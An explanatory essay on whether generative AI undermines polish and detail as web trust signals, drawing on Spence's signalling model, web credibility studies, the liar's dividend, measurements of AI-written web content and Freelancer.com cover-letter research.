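# Will generative AI collapse the value of web content as a trust signal?

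## What makes web content a trust signal, and what its collapse would look like

A trust signal is an observable feature of a piece of content, or of its source, from which a reader infers that the content is reliable. Web readers depend on such signals because they can seldom check a claim themselves. Someone who looks up a drug's side effects cannot rerun the clinical trial, so they judge the page by how professional it looks, how detailed it is, and whether a hospital or an anonymous blogger published it. Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video on request, has made several of these features very easy to produce. One forecast is that these features will lose their value and people will leave the open web for closed or credentialed channels. Closed channels use payment, membership or technical blocks to restrict who may read, post or copy. In credentialed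 channels, someone vouches for who may publish, as an editor does at a newspaper.

### How readers judge what they cannot check

Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002), in *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, asked 2,684 people to judge two live websites each, from a pool of 100, and sorted their 2,440 comments by the features they mentioned. The look of the site, such as its layout, typography and colours, came up in 46.1% of comments, name recognition and reputation in 14.1%, the tone of the writing in 9.0% and the identity of the site's operator in 8.8%. Fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy, although people in an earlier poll had called such things vital. Comments mentioned looks more often for finance sites (54.6%) than for health sites (41.8%). In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts cared much less about surface features and more about the breadth and depth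 of the information.

These comments cover features of the content (polish, detail, tone and apparent effort) and features of the source (a name, a reputation and an editor). Web addresses and logos look like features of the source, but a page's owner chooses them as freely as the typeface, and they mislead in the same way.

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, observed how 10 historians, 10 professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates decided what to believe on live websites. One task compared an article from the American Academy of Pediatrics, a professional body of 64,000 members, with one from the American College of Pediatricians, a splinter group of perhaps 200 to 500 that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's site had an official-looking logo and a sober "About Us" page. Every fact checker judged the Academy more reliable, while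 historians often thought both sites were reliable and the students overwhelmingly preferred the College. On a scale from 0 to 2 for the quality of their conclusions about the College, the fact checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16.

The fact checkers did better because they left the page. One spent eight seconds on the College's site before searching for what others had written about the organisation. The sample is small, but the gap is very wide, and it appeared years before anyone could generate a website with a prompt. Surface features were already a poor guide, even for clever readers, when a publisher took the trouble to get them right.

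### Why a signal has to cost something

The standard explanation of why such features are informative comes from labour economics. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who cannot see how productive applicants are before hiring them and must judge by the attributes they can see. He used "indices" for attributes that applicants cannot change at will, such as age, and "signals" for those they can acquire at a cost, such as education. A signal separates more productive applicants from less productive ones only if it costs the more productive ones less.

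Spence's example has two groups of workers, worth 1 and 2 to the employer. Reaching education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y*, in money and effort, and a more productive worker *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement is worth 1 extra. Less productive workers won't meet it if *y*\* is more than 1, and more productive workers will if *y*\*/2 is less than 1, meaning *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups perfectly, even though education in this model makes nobody more productive.

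Polish on the web worked in roughly this way. A publisher with editors and real knowledge of a subject could produce a clean, detailed, well-organised page more easily than a careless or dishonest one could. If producing such a page becomes equally easy for both, no required level of polish can separate them. Spence showed that a job requirement can persist even then. Everyone meets it because anyone who doesn't is marked down, and the employer learns nothing from it.

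Lower costs alone would not make a signal fail. If a tool cut the cost of education tenfold for both groups in Spence's example, the education requirement that separates them would move from between 1 and 2 to between 10 and 20, and an employer could still tell them apart by raising the requirement. The signal fails when the cost gap between the groups closes, or when the requirement cannot be raised any further. Spence noted that signalling also needs enough levels of the signal in the right range of cost. Grammar and layout have few levels, since a page with no mistakes cannot be made more correct. Detail can be increased further, but a language model can supply plausible detail without the knowledge that writers once needed to produce it.

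Senders who return repeatedly can build a reputation by reporting accurately. Spence's job seekers enter the market too rarely to do this, so they need costly signals instead. A newspaper or a medical society can build a reputation, and a false article today can lose it readers later. AI can write an article cheaply, but it cannot supply twenty years of past articles that people remember and have checked. Cheap generation therefore threatens trust signals in the content itself more than those that come from its source.

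The protection is only partial. Ferrara (2026) points out in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models also fabricate identities: cloned voices, forged documents, and online personas that stay consistent over time and so pass for credible witnesses. Because an impostor can use a trusted name as well as a professional layout, the name helps readers only as far as they can confirm that the content came from the name's owner.

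### How polish can stop meaning anything

Spence described reading a signal as revising a prior probability into a posterior one. The size of the revision depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often the signal appears with reliable content as with unreliable content. Multiplying the prior odds that the content is reliable by this ratio gives the new odds, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

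In an invented example, half of the pages on a subject are reliable. Before generative AI, 80% of the reliable pages and 20% of the unreliable ones look polished, so reliable pages are 4 times as likely to be polished. Seeing that a page is polished raises a reader's estimate that it is reliable from 50% to 80%. After AI tools spread, 90% of the reliable pages and 80% of the unreliable ones look polished. Reliable pages are then only 1.125 times as likely to be polished, and seeing polish raises the reader's estimate from 50% to only 53%.

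| | Reliable pages that look polished | Unreliable pages that look polished | Likelihood ratio of polish | Chance that a polished page is reliable | Chance that an unpolished page is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 400 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| After | 450 of 500 | 400 of 500 | 1.125 | 53% | 33% |

In both rows, 500 of the 1,000 pages are reliable, but after the change they are much harder to sort by polish. A reader who believes polished pages and rejects the rest judges 800 pages correctly before the change and 550 after it, and believes 400 unreliable pages instead of 100. A rough-looking page now shifts the odds of reliability more than a polished one does, but only 150 pages still look rough.

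A flood of bad pages would be a separate harm. If AI also tripled the number of unreliable pages, the prior that a page is reliable would fall from 50% to 25%. Polish would then raise it to 27% at the new ratio, compared with 57% at the old one. How much of the web AI writes is thus a separate question from whether readers can still tell good pages from bad.

### Four tests of collapse

"Collapse" can mean almost anything unless it is tied to things that evidence could refute. Four are needed.

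1. The signal stops predicting quality. Its likelihood ratio falls to about 1, which researchers can check wherever they can measure quality later and independently.
2. Users stop relying on it. Employers no longer pay for it, or readers no longer let it sway them.
3. Users move to closed or credentialed channels. They might instead check more, read less or put up with more errors, and none of these narrows access to anything.
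4. AI is the cause. Paywalls, spam and changes to search engines all have histories of their own, so the evidence has to separate AI from them, for instance by comparing similar markets that AI did and did not reach.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that on the freelance marketplace Freelancer.com, a well-tailored written proposal predicted successful work before language models spread but not afterwards, and that employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply. This is evidence about prediction and reliance, but it does not by itself show anyone moving to a closed channel.

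People can trust a signal more or less than its predictive value warrants. In Spence's hiring model, the employer learns after hiring whether the applicant was good and adjusts later judgments. A reader of an inaccurate page about tax law may never learn that it was wrong, and can keep trusting polished writing long after polish has stopped predicting accuracy. People can also stop trusting evidence that is still good.

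### The liar's dividend

Chesney and Citron (2019) described the best-known form of that opposite error in *Deep Fakes*, calling it the liar's dividend. When the public knows that convincing fakes exist, someone incriminated by a genuine recording can call it fake, and people are more likely to believe them. The dividend grows as the public learns more about fakes. Because it depends on how common people believe fakes are, liars can benefit even while nearly all recordings are authentic.

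Politicians have tried to dismiss real videos as AI-generated. *CivicBench* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated political video, cites a news report in which President Trump called a video of items thrown from the White House AI after his own team had indicated that it was real. In court, such a claim can have procedural value even if the judges do not accept it in the end. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), a paper on the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who faces a video of an unlawful order and replies that someone cloned the audio.

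*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation. In five survey experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals and then read the politician's false rebuttal. These rebuttals raised support for the politician across partisan groups, and did so more than silence or an apology. They worked against written reports but largely failed against video, except in one study where a claim that attacked the politician's opponents had some effect. The claims did not lower general trust in the media.

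The difference between text and video fits the likelihood ratio, because written reports have always been easy to invent, while convincing video used to be hard to fake. Realistic video has become much easier to generate since the experiments appeared in early 2024. If audiences come to regard video as they regarded text in these experiments, the dividend should spread to video.

### Rival forecasts

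The gloomiest forecast is general distrust. Ferrara argues that as synthetic content, meaning media that a model has generated or substantially edited, becomes ubiquitous, societies "may rationally discount digital evidence altogether". On this account, people may become credulous and believe convincing fabrications, or become cynical and believe nothing, not even true evidence. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reported in September that experts had the same worry about AI-made campaign advertisements in the United States. It is rational to ignore polish once its likelihood ratio is near 1, but ignoring a well-sourced recording because some recordings are fake is a mistake, and the forecast comes true only if many people make that mistake. Ferrara supports the forecast with an argument and cases rather than a measurement of public trust, though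 the paper does name things to measure, including more frequent strategic denials and slower corrections.

Others expect that if content features stop being informative and reputations still are, readers will rely more on reputations, much as the fact checkers did in 2017. Ferrara also predicts a growing reliance on authenticated channels for critical information, and recommends that institutions move from "artifact-based trust", which depends on whether a thing looks authentic, to "process-based trust", which depends on how it was made and transmitted. Some firms already do something similar with expense claims. Since AI-made receipts became a problem, they check a receipt's metadata and compare it with other records instead of just glancing at it. Relying on reputation and verification may make it harder for people without lawyers, verified identities or institutional backing to get a hearing,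 even if they are honest.

Readers might also let an AI assistant read pages and judge their credibility for them. Search engines offer a precedent. Wineburg and McGrew cite a 2010 study in which Eszter Hargittai and colleagues watched more than a hundred college students search the web and found that they overwhelmingly relied on Google to judge credibility, trusting a site more the higher it ranked. A page's polish would then hardly matter to readers, who may never see it. They would depend on which sources the assistant selects, and its answer is fluent whether those sources are good or bad.

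The remaining forecast is that little will change. Schiff and colleagues summarise research which holds that misinformation persuades less than people fear, because it makes up a small part of most people's news and chiefly reaches committed partisans. A Sudanese case supports this forecast. In March 2024 the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould posted an AI-generated recording that purported to show General al-Burhan, the head of Sudan's army, ordering attacks on civilians. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that only 10.3% of the comments mentioned the use of AI. Most people who distrusted the post did so because it clashed with their politics. Readers who never relied on a recording's quality to judge it lose little when that quality becomes easy to produce.

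The record of earlier warnings also supports the forecast. In 2002 Fogg and colleagues expected that if people could not reliably assess the web's credibility, they would eventually stop using it "for anything that really matters". Fifteen years later the Stanford students could not tell a splinter group from a professional association, yet they still reported spending at least four hours online every day. Political posts are an easy case for the forecast, however, because party loyalty shapes readers' judgment before they read. It doesn't help them judge an unfamiliar shop or a page about mortgage rates. In 2002 people based much of their judgment of such pages on how they looked, so the loss of that signal should show there first.

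## How much of the web is written by AI

According to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), a 2022 report from Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Published measurements range from 10% to 74%, mostly because the studies count different things.

### What each study counts

Most of the studies draw on Common Crawl, a public archive that captures a large sample of the open web about once a month. Researchers run each page's text through a detector, a program that looks for wording patterns more common in AI writing than in human writing. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) covers 5.1 million pages in all languages, captured between January 2019 and August 2026, and counts a page if AI generated or edited its text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With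 AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center essay, uses 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls.

Both studies measure AI's share of all the pages on the web at one moment, including those that people wrote long before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI's share is much higher in counts of new pages. Bestvater and colleagues made one such count using pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Pew Research Center notes in its methodology that only 10% to 15% of pages give a date, and that these are not a random subset of the web.

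Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English pages by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, and judged each page by its longest paragraph. The marketing agency Graphite, in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (May 2026), counted only English articles of at least 100 words that detectors judged mostly AI-written. He and Govindan (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted whole websites made mostly of machine text. They also cite the highest figure, from a 2025 study of 900,000 pages by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing software. Ahrefs counted new pages that "include AI content", so a page written by a person could qualify with a single AI paragraph.

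| Study | What it counts | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages with enough text to judge, any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in January to July 2026, if mostly machine text | 21% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
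| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026, if mostly AI text | 50% |
| Ahrefs | New pages with any AI text, 2025 | 74% |

Both 35% figures rely on detectors from one company, Pangram, so they are not fully independent. Pangram also gave free credits to the teams led by Dolezal and Visokay, though both teams report that the company had no say in their research. Graphite averaged Pangram's results with those of two rival detectors, GPTZero and Copyleaks, and all three showed a similar trend.

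### Why a flat share of new articles still raises the total

Graphite found that AI's share of new articles jumped to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release, reached 48% after two years and then stopped rising. It was 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025 and 49.9% a year later. AI's share of the whole web can keep growing all the same, because each year's new pages contain more AI text than the older pages they join:

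yearly rise in AI's share of the web = (new pages as a share of the web) × (AI's share of new pages − AI's share of existing pages)

Suppose the web starts with no AI text, a fifth of its pages at the end of each year are new, and AI writes half of those new pages. AI's share of the web is then 10% after one year, 18% after two, 24% after three and 30% after four. The share grows more slowly each year and never passes 50%.

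Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up instead. AI's share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. Graphite's numbers alone cannot explain that acceleration. In a rough calculation for English pages, AI's share of new articles averaged about 35% in the earlier period and 50% in the later one, while its share of all pages averaged about 9% and 24%. The gap between the two shares is 26 points in both periods, so the calculation predicts the same growth in each, but growth on English pages rose from 6.7 to 10.8 points a year.

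New pages may be replacing old ones faster, or AI may have spread fastest on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as the service pages of plumbers and clinics. He and Govindan often found businesses of this kind using machine text. Owners may also have rewritten old pages with AI, which would raise AI's share without adding pages. None of the studies separates these causes.

### Correcting for detector errors

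Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. Sensitivity is the share of AI text that a detector catches. Specificity is the share of human text that it correctly passes, and the false-positive rate is the remainder, the human text that it wrongly flags. The flagged share of a sample therefore mixes correct and mistaken flags:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

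Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 10% of pages, wrongly flags 1% of human pages and catches only 50% of AI pages, the true share of AI pages is (10 − 1) / (50 − 1), or about 18%. Out of 1,000 pages, about 184 contain AI text, and the detector catches 92 of them. It also flags about 8 of the 816 human pages, which brings the total flagged to 100.

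Visokay and colleagues measured false positives on pages captured before 2022, when the web held so little AI text that nearly every flag was a mistake. Their main detector, a free version of Pangram, flagged 4.5% of these English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. On text known to come from AI, it caught 72% of the fully AI-generated English texts in RAID, a standard benchmark, and 94% of texts co-written by people and a model, but only 36% of AI text in other languages. A second detector, Binoculars, which also scored the English pages, caught 73% of the fully AI-generated text but only 34% of the co-written text. A statistical model then combined both detectors' results and corrected for their errors separately by language, length, type of web address and position in the web's network of links.

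These error rates explain little of the gap with Pew. The fair comparison is with the English-only pages in Visokay and colleagues' sample, where AI's share was 32.8%, 23 points above Pew's 10%. Pew used the same free version of Pangram, which flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting for that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72% raises Pew's figure to about 13%. For the true share to be 33%, the detector would have had to miss more than 70% of AI pages.

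Much of the gap comes from which pages are counted. Visokay and colleagues stripped out menus and other boilerplate and dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42% of the captured pages. They estimate that without these steps the same detector would flag 13% to 19% of English pages. Pew's 10% lies below this range, although they describe the range as bracketing it. Different detector settings may account for the rest of the gap. The detector's false positive rate was about 1% in Pew's version and 4.5% in theirs, which suggests that Pew's was stricter.

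The 24% figure also depends on the assumption that the detectors' accuracy changed only once, after 2021. Visokay and colleagues made this assumption because the data cannot fully separate an increase in AI text from an increase in detector mistakes, which could happen if, for example, people's writing changed. Under 15 variants of the model that kept this assumption, the estimate for August 2026 stayed between 22% and 24%. In a small trial that let the false-positive rate keep drifting, it fell to between 9% and 22%. The rise since 2022 is hardly in doubt, but the level is less certain than the published interval of 22.9% to 24.4% implies.

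Researchers can correct for AI detectors' errors across millions of pages, but not in a single text. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review, days after awarding the prize, because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the story as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

### The 90% forecast

No count of AI text comes close to 90%, not even Ahrefs' count of new pages with any AI text. AI's share of all pages would reach 90% in about eight years if it kept rising by 8.1 points a year, but it would never reach 90% if AI's share of new pages stayed near half.

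These studies cover only part of online content. Common Crawl cannot reach pages behind logins, inside apps or on sites that block crawlers, which leaves out many of the major social platforms. The studies also skip short posts, on which detectors are unreliable, and none of them counts images or video. The forecast has failed for long-form text on the open web, but these studies cannot test it for other online content.

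### Where AI text is common and where it is rare

Visokay and colleagues sorted web domains, such as wikipedia.org, into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises with the number and importance of the other domains that link to a domain. The top tier contains a few hundred domains, including WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site, and 11.6% of its pages contain AI text. The lowest tier contains 90% of all domains, including those of a German hair salon and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and 27.5% of its pages contain AI text. Differences between the tiers in language, length and type of address explain almost none of this gap. The two lowest tiers hold about 70% of the pages and produced 79% of the increase in AI text since December 2021.

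The share of AI text varies even more by type of address. In Pew's 2026 samples, about 9% of .com pages showed signs of AI, compared with 4.6% of .org pages and about 1% of .edu and .gov pages. Visokay and colleagues found higher levels but the same order: 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. The .edu and .gov domains are credentialed channels, since only recognised American colleges can register a .edu address and only government bodies a .gov one. These restrictions are much older than ChatGPT, and a low share of AI text does not show that readers have moved to these domains or that their pages are accurate.

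Of pages with 300 words or more, 30% contained AI text, about twice the share among shorter pages. Length helps a page look thorough, but it is now also associated with AI writing. The comparison assumes that detectors catch AI text equally well at every length, but they tend to do worse on short texts.

Most people spend more time on well-known sites than on small ones such as a hair salon's, so they probably see less AI text on a typical visit than a typical page contains. However, links are only a rough guide to visits, and search can send people to little-known sites.

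### Sites made mostly of machine text

He and Govindan looked for websites that people had written little of. Because detectors often misjudge single pages, they scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. On sites whose origin they knew, the classifier labelled 0.12% of human-written sites as machine-written and missed about 2% of machine-written ones. Among sites that Common Crawl first archived in late 2022, 2.0% consisted mostly of machine text. The share rose to 25.0% for sites first archived in the first half of 2025 and was 20.9% for those first archived from January to July 2026.

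The recent dip probably reflects a failing detector. He and Govindan's method missed all 67 test sites they built in September 2026 with an AI tool from Wix, a website-building company, and every test site they made with GPT-6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector recognised all the new Wix sites, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the free one. He and Govindan therefore treat their figures as lower bounds. Visokay and colleagues also relied on free detectors, so their figures for 2026 may be too low as well.

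Sites made mostly of machine text do reach readers. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and for 44% of them at least one of the top ten results led to such a site. These sites had a median position of 12, against 11 for the others. Graphite, by contrast, reports that mostly AI-written articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT. Both findings can be right, because the studies examined different search engines and different units (sites and articles).

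Some of the sites benefit from trust earned by an earlier publisher at the same address. About two thirds of the machine-text sites in Bing's results had pages in the Internet Archive from before 2023, and a third of those had been almost unused or had become inactive before they filled up with new text. CGS.org once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic posts on subjects from weather to tattoos, so a reader who assumed that its established address meant an established publisher would be wrong. Bylines can also mislead. One group of 18 sites that share an advertising account has more than 290,000 posts on recipes, homes and lifestyle, and each site credits all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait.

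Much of this text seems to be published for money. Nearly 80% of the machine-text sites in Common Crawl had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites. Only 3.1% asked readers to subscribe or donate, compared with 8.6% of other sites, so they seem to earn from one-off visits. Spence's argument about reputation fits them well, because a publisher that doesn't expect its readers to return loses little by disappointing them.

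### Whether the web has become less accurate

Dolezal and colleagues found no evidence that months with more AI text on the web also had more false claims. They had a language model extract up to five checkable claims from each page, and 50 people then looked for evidence on them in established sources. The correlation between the share of AI text and the share of claims that the evidence contradicted was −0.19, which could be due to chance (p = 0.27).

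This evidence is reassuring but weak. Each person checked claims from five articles, so the test covered at most 250 articles, fewer than eight for each of the 33 months, and could easily have missed a modest rise in errors. It also counted a claim as false only if reliable sources contradicted it. An invented detail that no other source mentions would have been classed separately as having insufficient evidence.

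In months with more AI text, web pages were more similar in meaning, and more of them had a positive tone. AI pages scored 33% higher than other pages on a measure of how similar two pages are in meaning, and their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high (0.70 against 0.34). AI may not be the only reason for the difference in tone, because sites with machine-written text are more often commercial, and commercial writing tends to be positive. Dolezal and colleagues found no significant change in how similar writing styles are, how often pages link to outside sources or how repetitive the text is.

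The public expects more harm than Dolezal and colleagues found. In their survey of 853 people, nearly all in the United States, most believed that false information was becoming more common online as AI text spread, and 83% believed that individual writing styles were disappearing. Among those who took a side, 88% of people who rarely used AI believed in such harms, compared with 76% of regular users. If readers act on these beliefs, they may start to distrust pages that are no less accurate than before, which is the same mistake that the liar's dividend depends on.

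## Cover letters on Freelancer.com

Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short remote tasks such as repairing a website, stores every application, every reply from an employer and the rating the employer gives when the work is done. These records help researchers check whether an employer was right to trust an applicant, which they can seldom do for a reader who trusted a web page. Two teams of economists have used the records to study what happened to cover letters when AI let applicants write them with almost no effort.

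An employer on Freelancer.com posts a short job description and a budget. Workers respond with a price, called a bid, and a written proposal that serves as a cover letter. The platform ranks applicants mainly by a reputation score based on their past jobs and reviews. The employer may open a private chat with some applicants, which economists call a callback, and then hires one applicant or nobody.

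On 19 April 2023, the platform launched the AI Bid Writer without advance notice. With one click, it wrote a cover letter tailored to the job description, which the worker could edit or send unchanged. Only members who paid for the Plus plan ($8.95 a month) or a higher one could use it. The platform did not tell employers which plan a worker had or whether the tool had written a letter.

### What the tool did to letters

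In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied more than 5 million cover letters for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by comparing the words of each letter with those of the job post, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. The score runs from 0 for no overlap to 1, and ignores style. Before the launch, a letter one standard deviation more tailored than another for the same job had a 17% better chance of winning it.

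To isolate the tool's effect, Cui and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They compared the change over time among the 3,853 workers who had access to the tool with the change among the 14,395 who did not, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. But OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks earlier, and the two groups may have adopted it at different rates. The researchers assume that GPT-4's effect had settled within a month.

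On that assumption, access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations, an average that includes many letters for which workers ignored the tool. For letters the tool wrote, the estimated gain was 1.31 standard deviations. Workers who had written generic letters gained the most, so the tool narrowed the gap between careful and careless applicants. In Spence's account, a costly signal fails when this gap narrows. Access may also have raised a worker's chance of a callback by about 5%, but that estimate is not robust to modest violations of the method's assumptions.

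The tool wrote 17% of all letters after the launch, enough to change how employers read the rest. Before the launch, about 7% of letters led to a callback, and a one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring raised that chance by about half a percentage point. Afterwards, the same increase raised it by about a quarter of a point, a fall of 52%. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. Both changes happened within a month and lasted.

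The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, some of which may have come from ChatGPT. Workers who wrote thoughtful letters by hand got less credit for them because competitors could generate one with a click.

The 52% figure compares the whole market before and after the launch, with no unaffected market for comparison, so it is weaker evidence of the cause than the tailoring result. The timing still suggests that AI was the cause. Galdin and Silbert, whose data start in 2021, found that the advantage of a well-tailored letter began to shrink after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and shrank further after the April launch. The 52% figure probably understates the total loss because its baseline begins seven weeks after ChatGPT's release.

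### Whether employers were right to discount them

Galdin and Silbert could check the employers' judgment against the work itself. They studied about 61,000 small coding jobs up to July 2024 and had a language model grade the cover letters on nine criteria, such as whether the writer had understood the goal of the job, for a combined score from 0 to 18. They also measured the time each worker took between opening the job post and applying, which averaged a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

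Before ChatGPT, the time a worker spent on a cover letter gave employers useful information. The same worker scored higher on letters that took longer, and among workers who got the job, each extra point went with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance of finishing it with a five-star rating. From March 2024 on, the estimated difference is zero. That estimate is based on only 1,659 hires, but its margin of error is narrow enough to exclude the old value. Letters from the platform's tool scored lower when workers spent more time on them.

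Employers had once valued an extra standard deviation in the score as much as a cut of about $26 in a worker's price, but they now valued it as much as a cut of about $15. If the score no longer predicts good work at all, they were still giving letters too much weight.

The spread of letter scores widened, from a standard deviation of 3.0 points to 4.6, so the letters did not all come to look alike. Employers could still tell a good letter from a bad one, but the difference no longer reflected the writer's effort.

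### A model of the market without letters

These comparisons do not show whom employers would have hired if letters had stayed informative, and AI changed other things at the same time, including how quickly freelancers can write code. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market before ChatGPT, estimated it from the records, and then removed the letters from it. The model works in four steps.

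1. Each worker has a cost *c*, the lowest pay at which they would take the job, and an ability *a*. They choose a bid *b* and an effort *e* to put into the letter. Effort costs them something whether or not they win, and it costs abler workers less.
2. Effort raises the letter's score, with some luck added.
3. The employer sees the score but neither the effort nor the ability. From the score and from visible traits such as reputation and country, the employer infers how able the senders of such letters are on average.
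4. The employer hires the applicant with the best mix of expected ability, price, visible traits and personal appeal, or hires nobody.

Each worker picks the bid and the effort that maximise

expected payoff = P(b, e) × (b − c) − e² / (2 × exp(a))

where P is the chance of winning the job. At the best level of effort, one more minute brings in as much as it costs:

(extra chance of winning per minute) × (b − c) = e / exp(a)

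The records contain the bids, the minutes spent, and how often each combination wins. A similar equation for the bid gives the worker's cost, *c*, which leaves ability, *a*, as the only unknown. Suppose two workers would each earn $50 above their cost, and an extra minute raises either one's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point. That minute is worth 5 cents to each of them. If one stops after one minute and the other after four, the model infers that effort costs the second worker a quarter as much, and treats that worker as more able.

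"Ability" in this model therefore means whatever makes a good letter easier to write. Employers had reason to pay for it because it was related to job performance. Among hired workers with equal letter scores, bids and reputations, those with higher estimated ability more often completed the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued one standard deviation of ability at $52. Letter scores had a correlation of 0.55 with ability, while reputation, country and the speed of applying together explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

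In the counterfactual, writing takes no effort, everyone can send a perfect letter, and employers ignore letters and judge workers by visible traits and price. Employers hire workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs, so they struggle to compete on price when they cannot show why they charge more. The largest drop, 24%, is among workers in the top fifth for both ability and cost.

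### Why total hiring barely moved

Cui and colleagues found no visible change after the launch in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or a finished project, or in bids or winning bids. The totals in the model show how this can be consistent with a 19% loss for the best workers.

| Outcome | Model, if letters lose all meaning | Freelancer.com, first five months of the tool |
|---|---|---|
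| Jobs that end in a hire | Fall from 40.9% to 40.2% | No visible change |
| Average winning bid | Falls from $108 to $103 | No visible change |
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | Falls by 19% | Not measured |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | Rises by 14% | Not measured |

A job is filled whether one applicant or another is hired. The model predicts a steady hiring rate, so a steady rate is not evidence against it.

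The real disagreement is about pay. In the model, letters lose all their meaning, but in mid-2023 they had lost only about half of their effect on callbacks, so winning bids should have fallen less than the model predicts, perhaps too little to detect. In Galdin and Silbert's longer records, the average winning bid fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 after it. That is close to the predicted drop, though prices may have fallen for other reasons.

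The observed totals cover only five months, don't show who got the jobs, and count a project as finished even if it was done badly. The model leaves out new things employers might do, such as chatting longer with applicants or setting a paid trial task, and any help that AI gives with the work itself. Its 19% is best read as the loss if employers found no new way to recognise ability. Cui and colleagues think that employers partly made up for weaker letters by relying on work histories, which is compatible with both results.

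Employers may not try very hard to find a new way to judge applicants, because in the model their overall gain rises by less than 1%. They hire less able workers but pay them less. Workers' gains fall by 4%.

### The cost to newcomers

After the launch, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22% stronger. This affected whom employers chatted with but not whom they hired. It may partly reflect the page layout, because the platform lists high scorers first and employers who no longer read letters closely may start there. Over the longer period that Galdin and Silbert cover, however, reputation also counted for more in hiring. Before ChatGPT, employers valued a standard deviation of reputation as much as a $28 reduction in price, and by 2024 they valued it as much as a $46 reduction.

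A worker earns reputation on Freelancer.com by getting jobs there, so a newcomer has none. A good cover letter used to be one way to get hired without it. In the model without letters, employers hire newcomers 6.7% less often and workers with low reputations 7.5% less often, but hire workers with high reputations 2.2% more often. Employers who cannot judge individual workers also rely more on country, so hiring rises 4.5% for workers from English-speaking countries and falls 2.5% for those from South Asia.

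The model's estimates also suggest that letters had been showing employers strengths in newcomers that an empty work history could not. In all 14 combinations of region and speed of applying, newcomers had a higher estimated average ability than workers with high reputations. This measure does leave out any skill that all high-reputation workers share, because the model counts that as part of the value of reputation.

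The newcomers' loss comes from Galdin and Silbert's model. Their estimates of which applications employers considered, based on clicks and scrolling, are more encouraging. Newcomers sent 8% of the considered applications before ChatGPT and 15% afterwards, as their share of all applications rose from 13% to 21%. Anyone could still apply, and reliance on track records makes entry harder without preventing it, much as endorsement rules do for first-time authors on the preprint archive arXiv.

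### An experiment on what evaluators can tell

In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026) tested directly whether AI makes expertise harder to recognise. In 2023 they asked 343 people to write job applications or start-up pitches, both in a field they knew and in one they didn't, first without ChatGPT and then with it. Another 801 people with hiring or investing experience each read eight texts, knowing which ones involved ChatGPT, and estimated the chance that the writer had real experience in the field.

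ChatGPT made the texts better and more alike, and raised the evaluators' errors by 4% to 9%, depending on the measure. Evaluators found it harder to tell who the experts were, but they did not mistake the better writing for expertise, since their average estimate was 45% with and without ChatGPT. With ChatGPT, they also offered about $2 more, on top of $37, for a background check or a market study.

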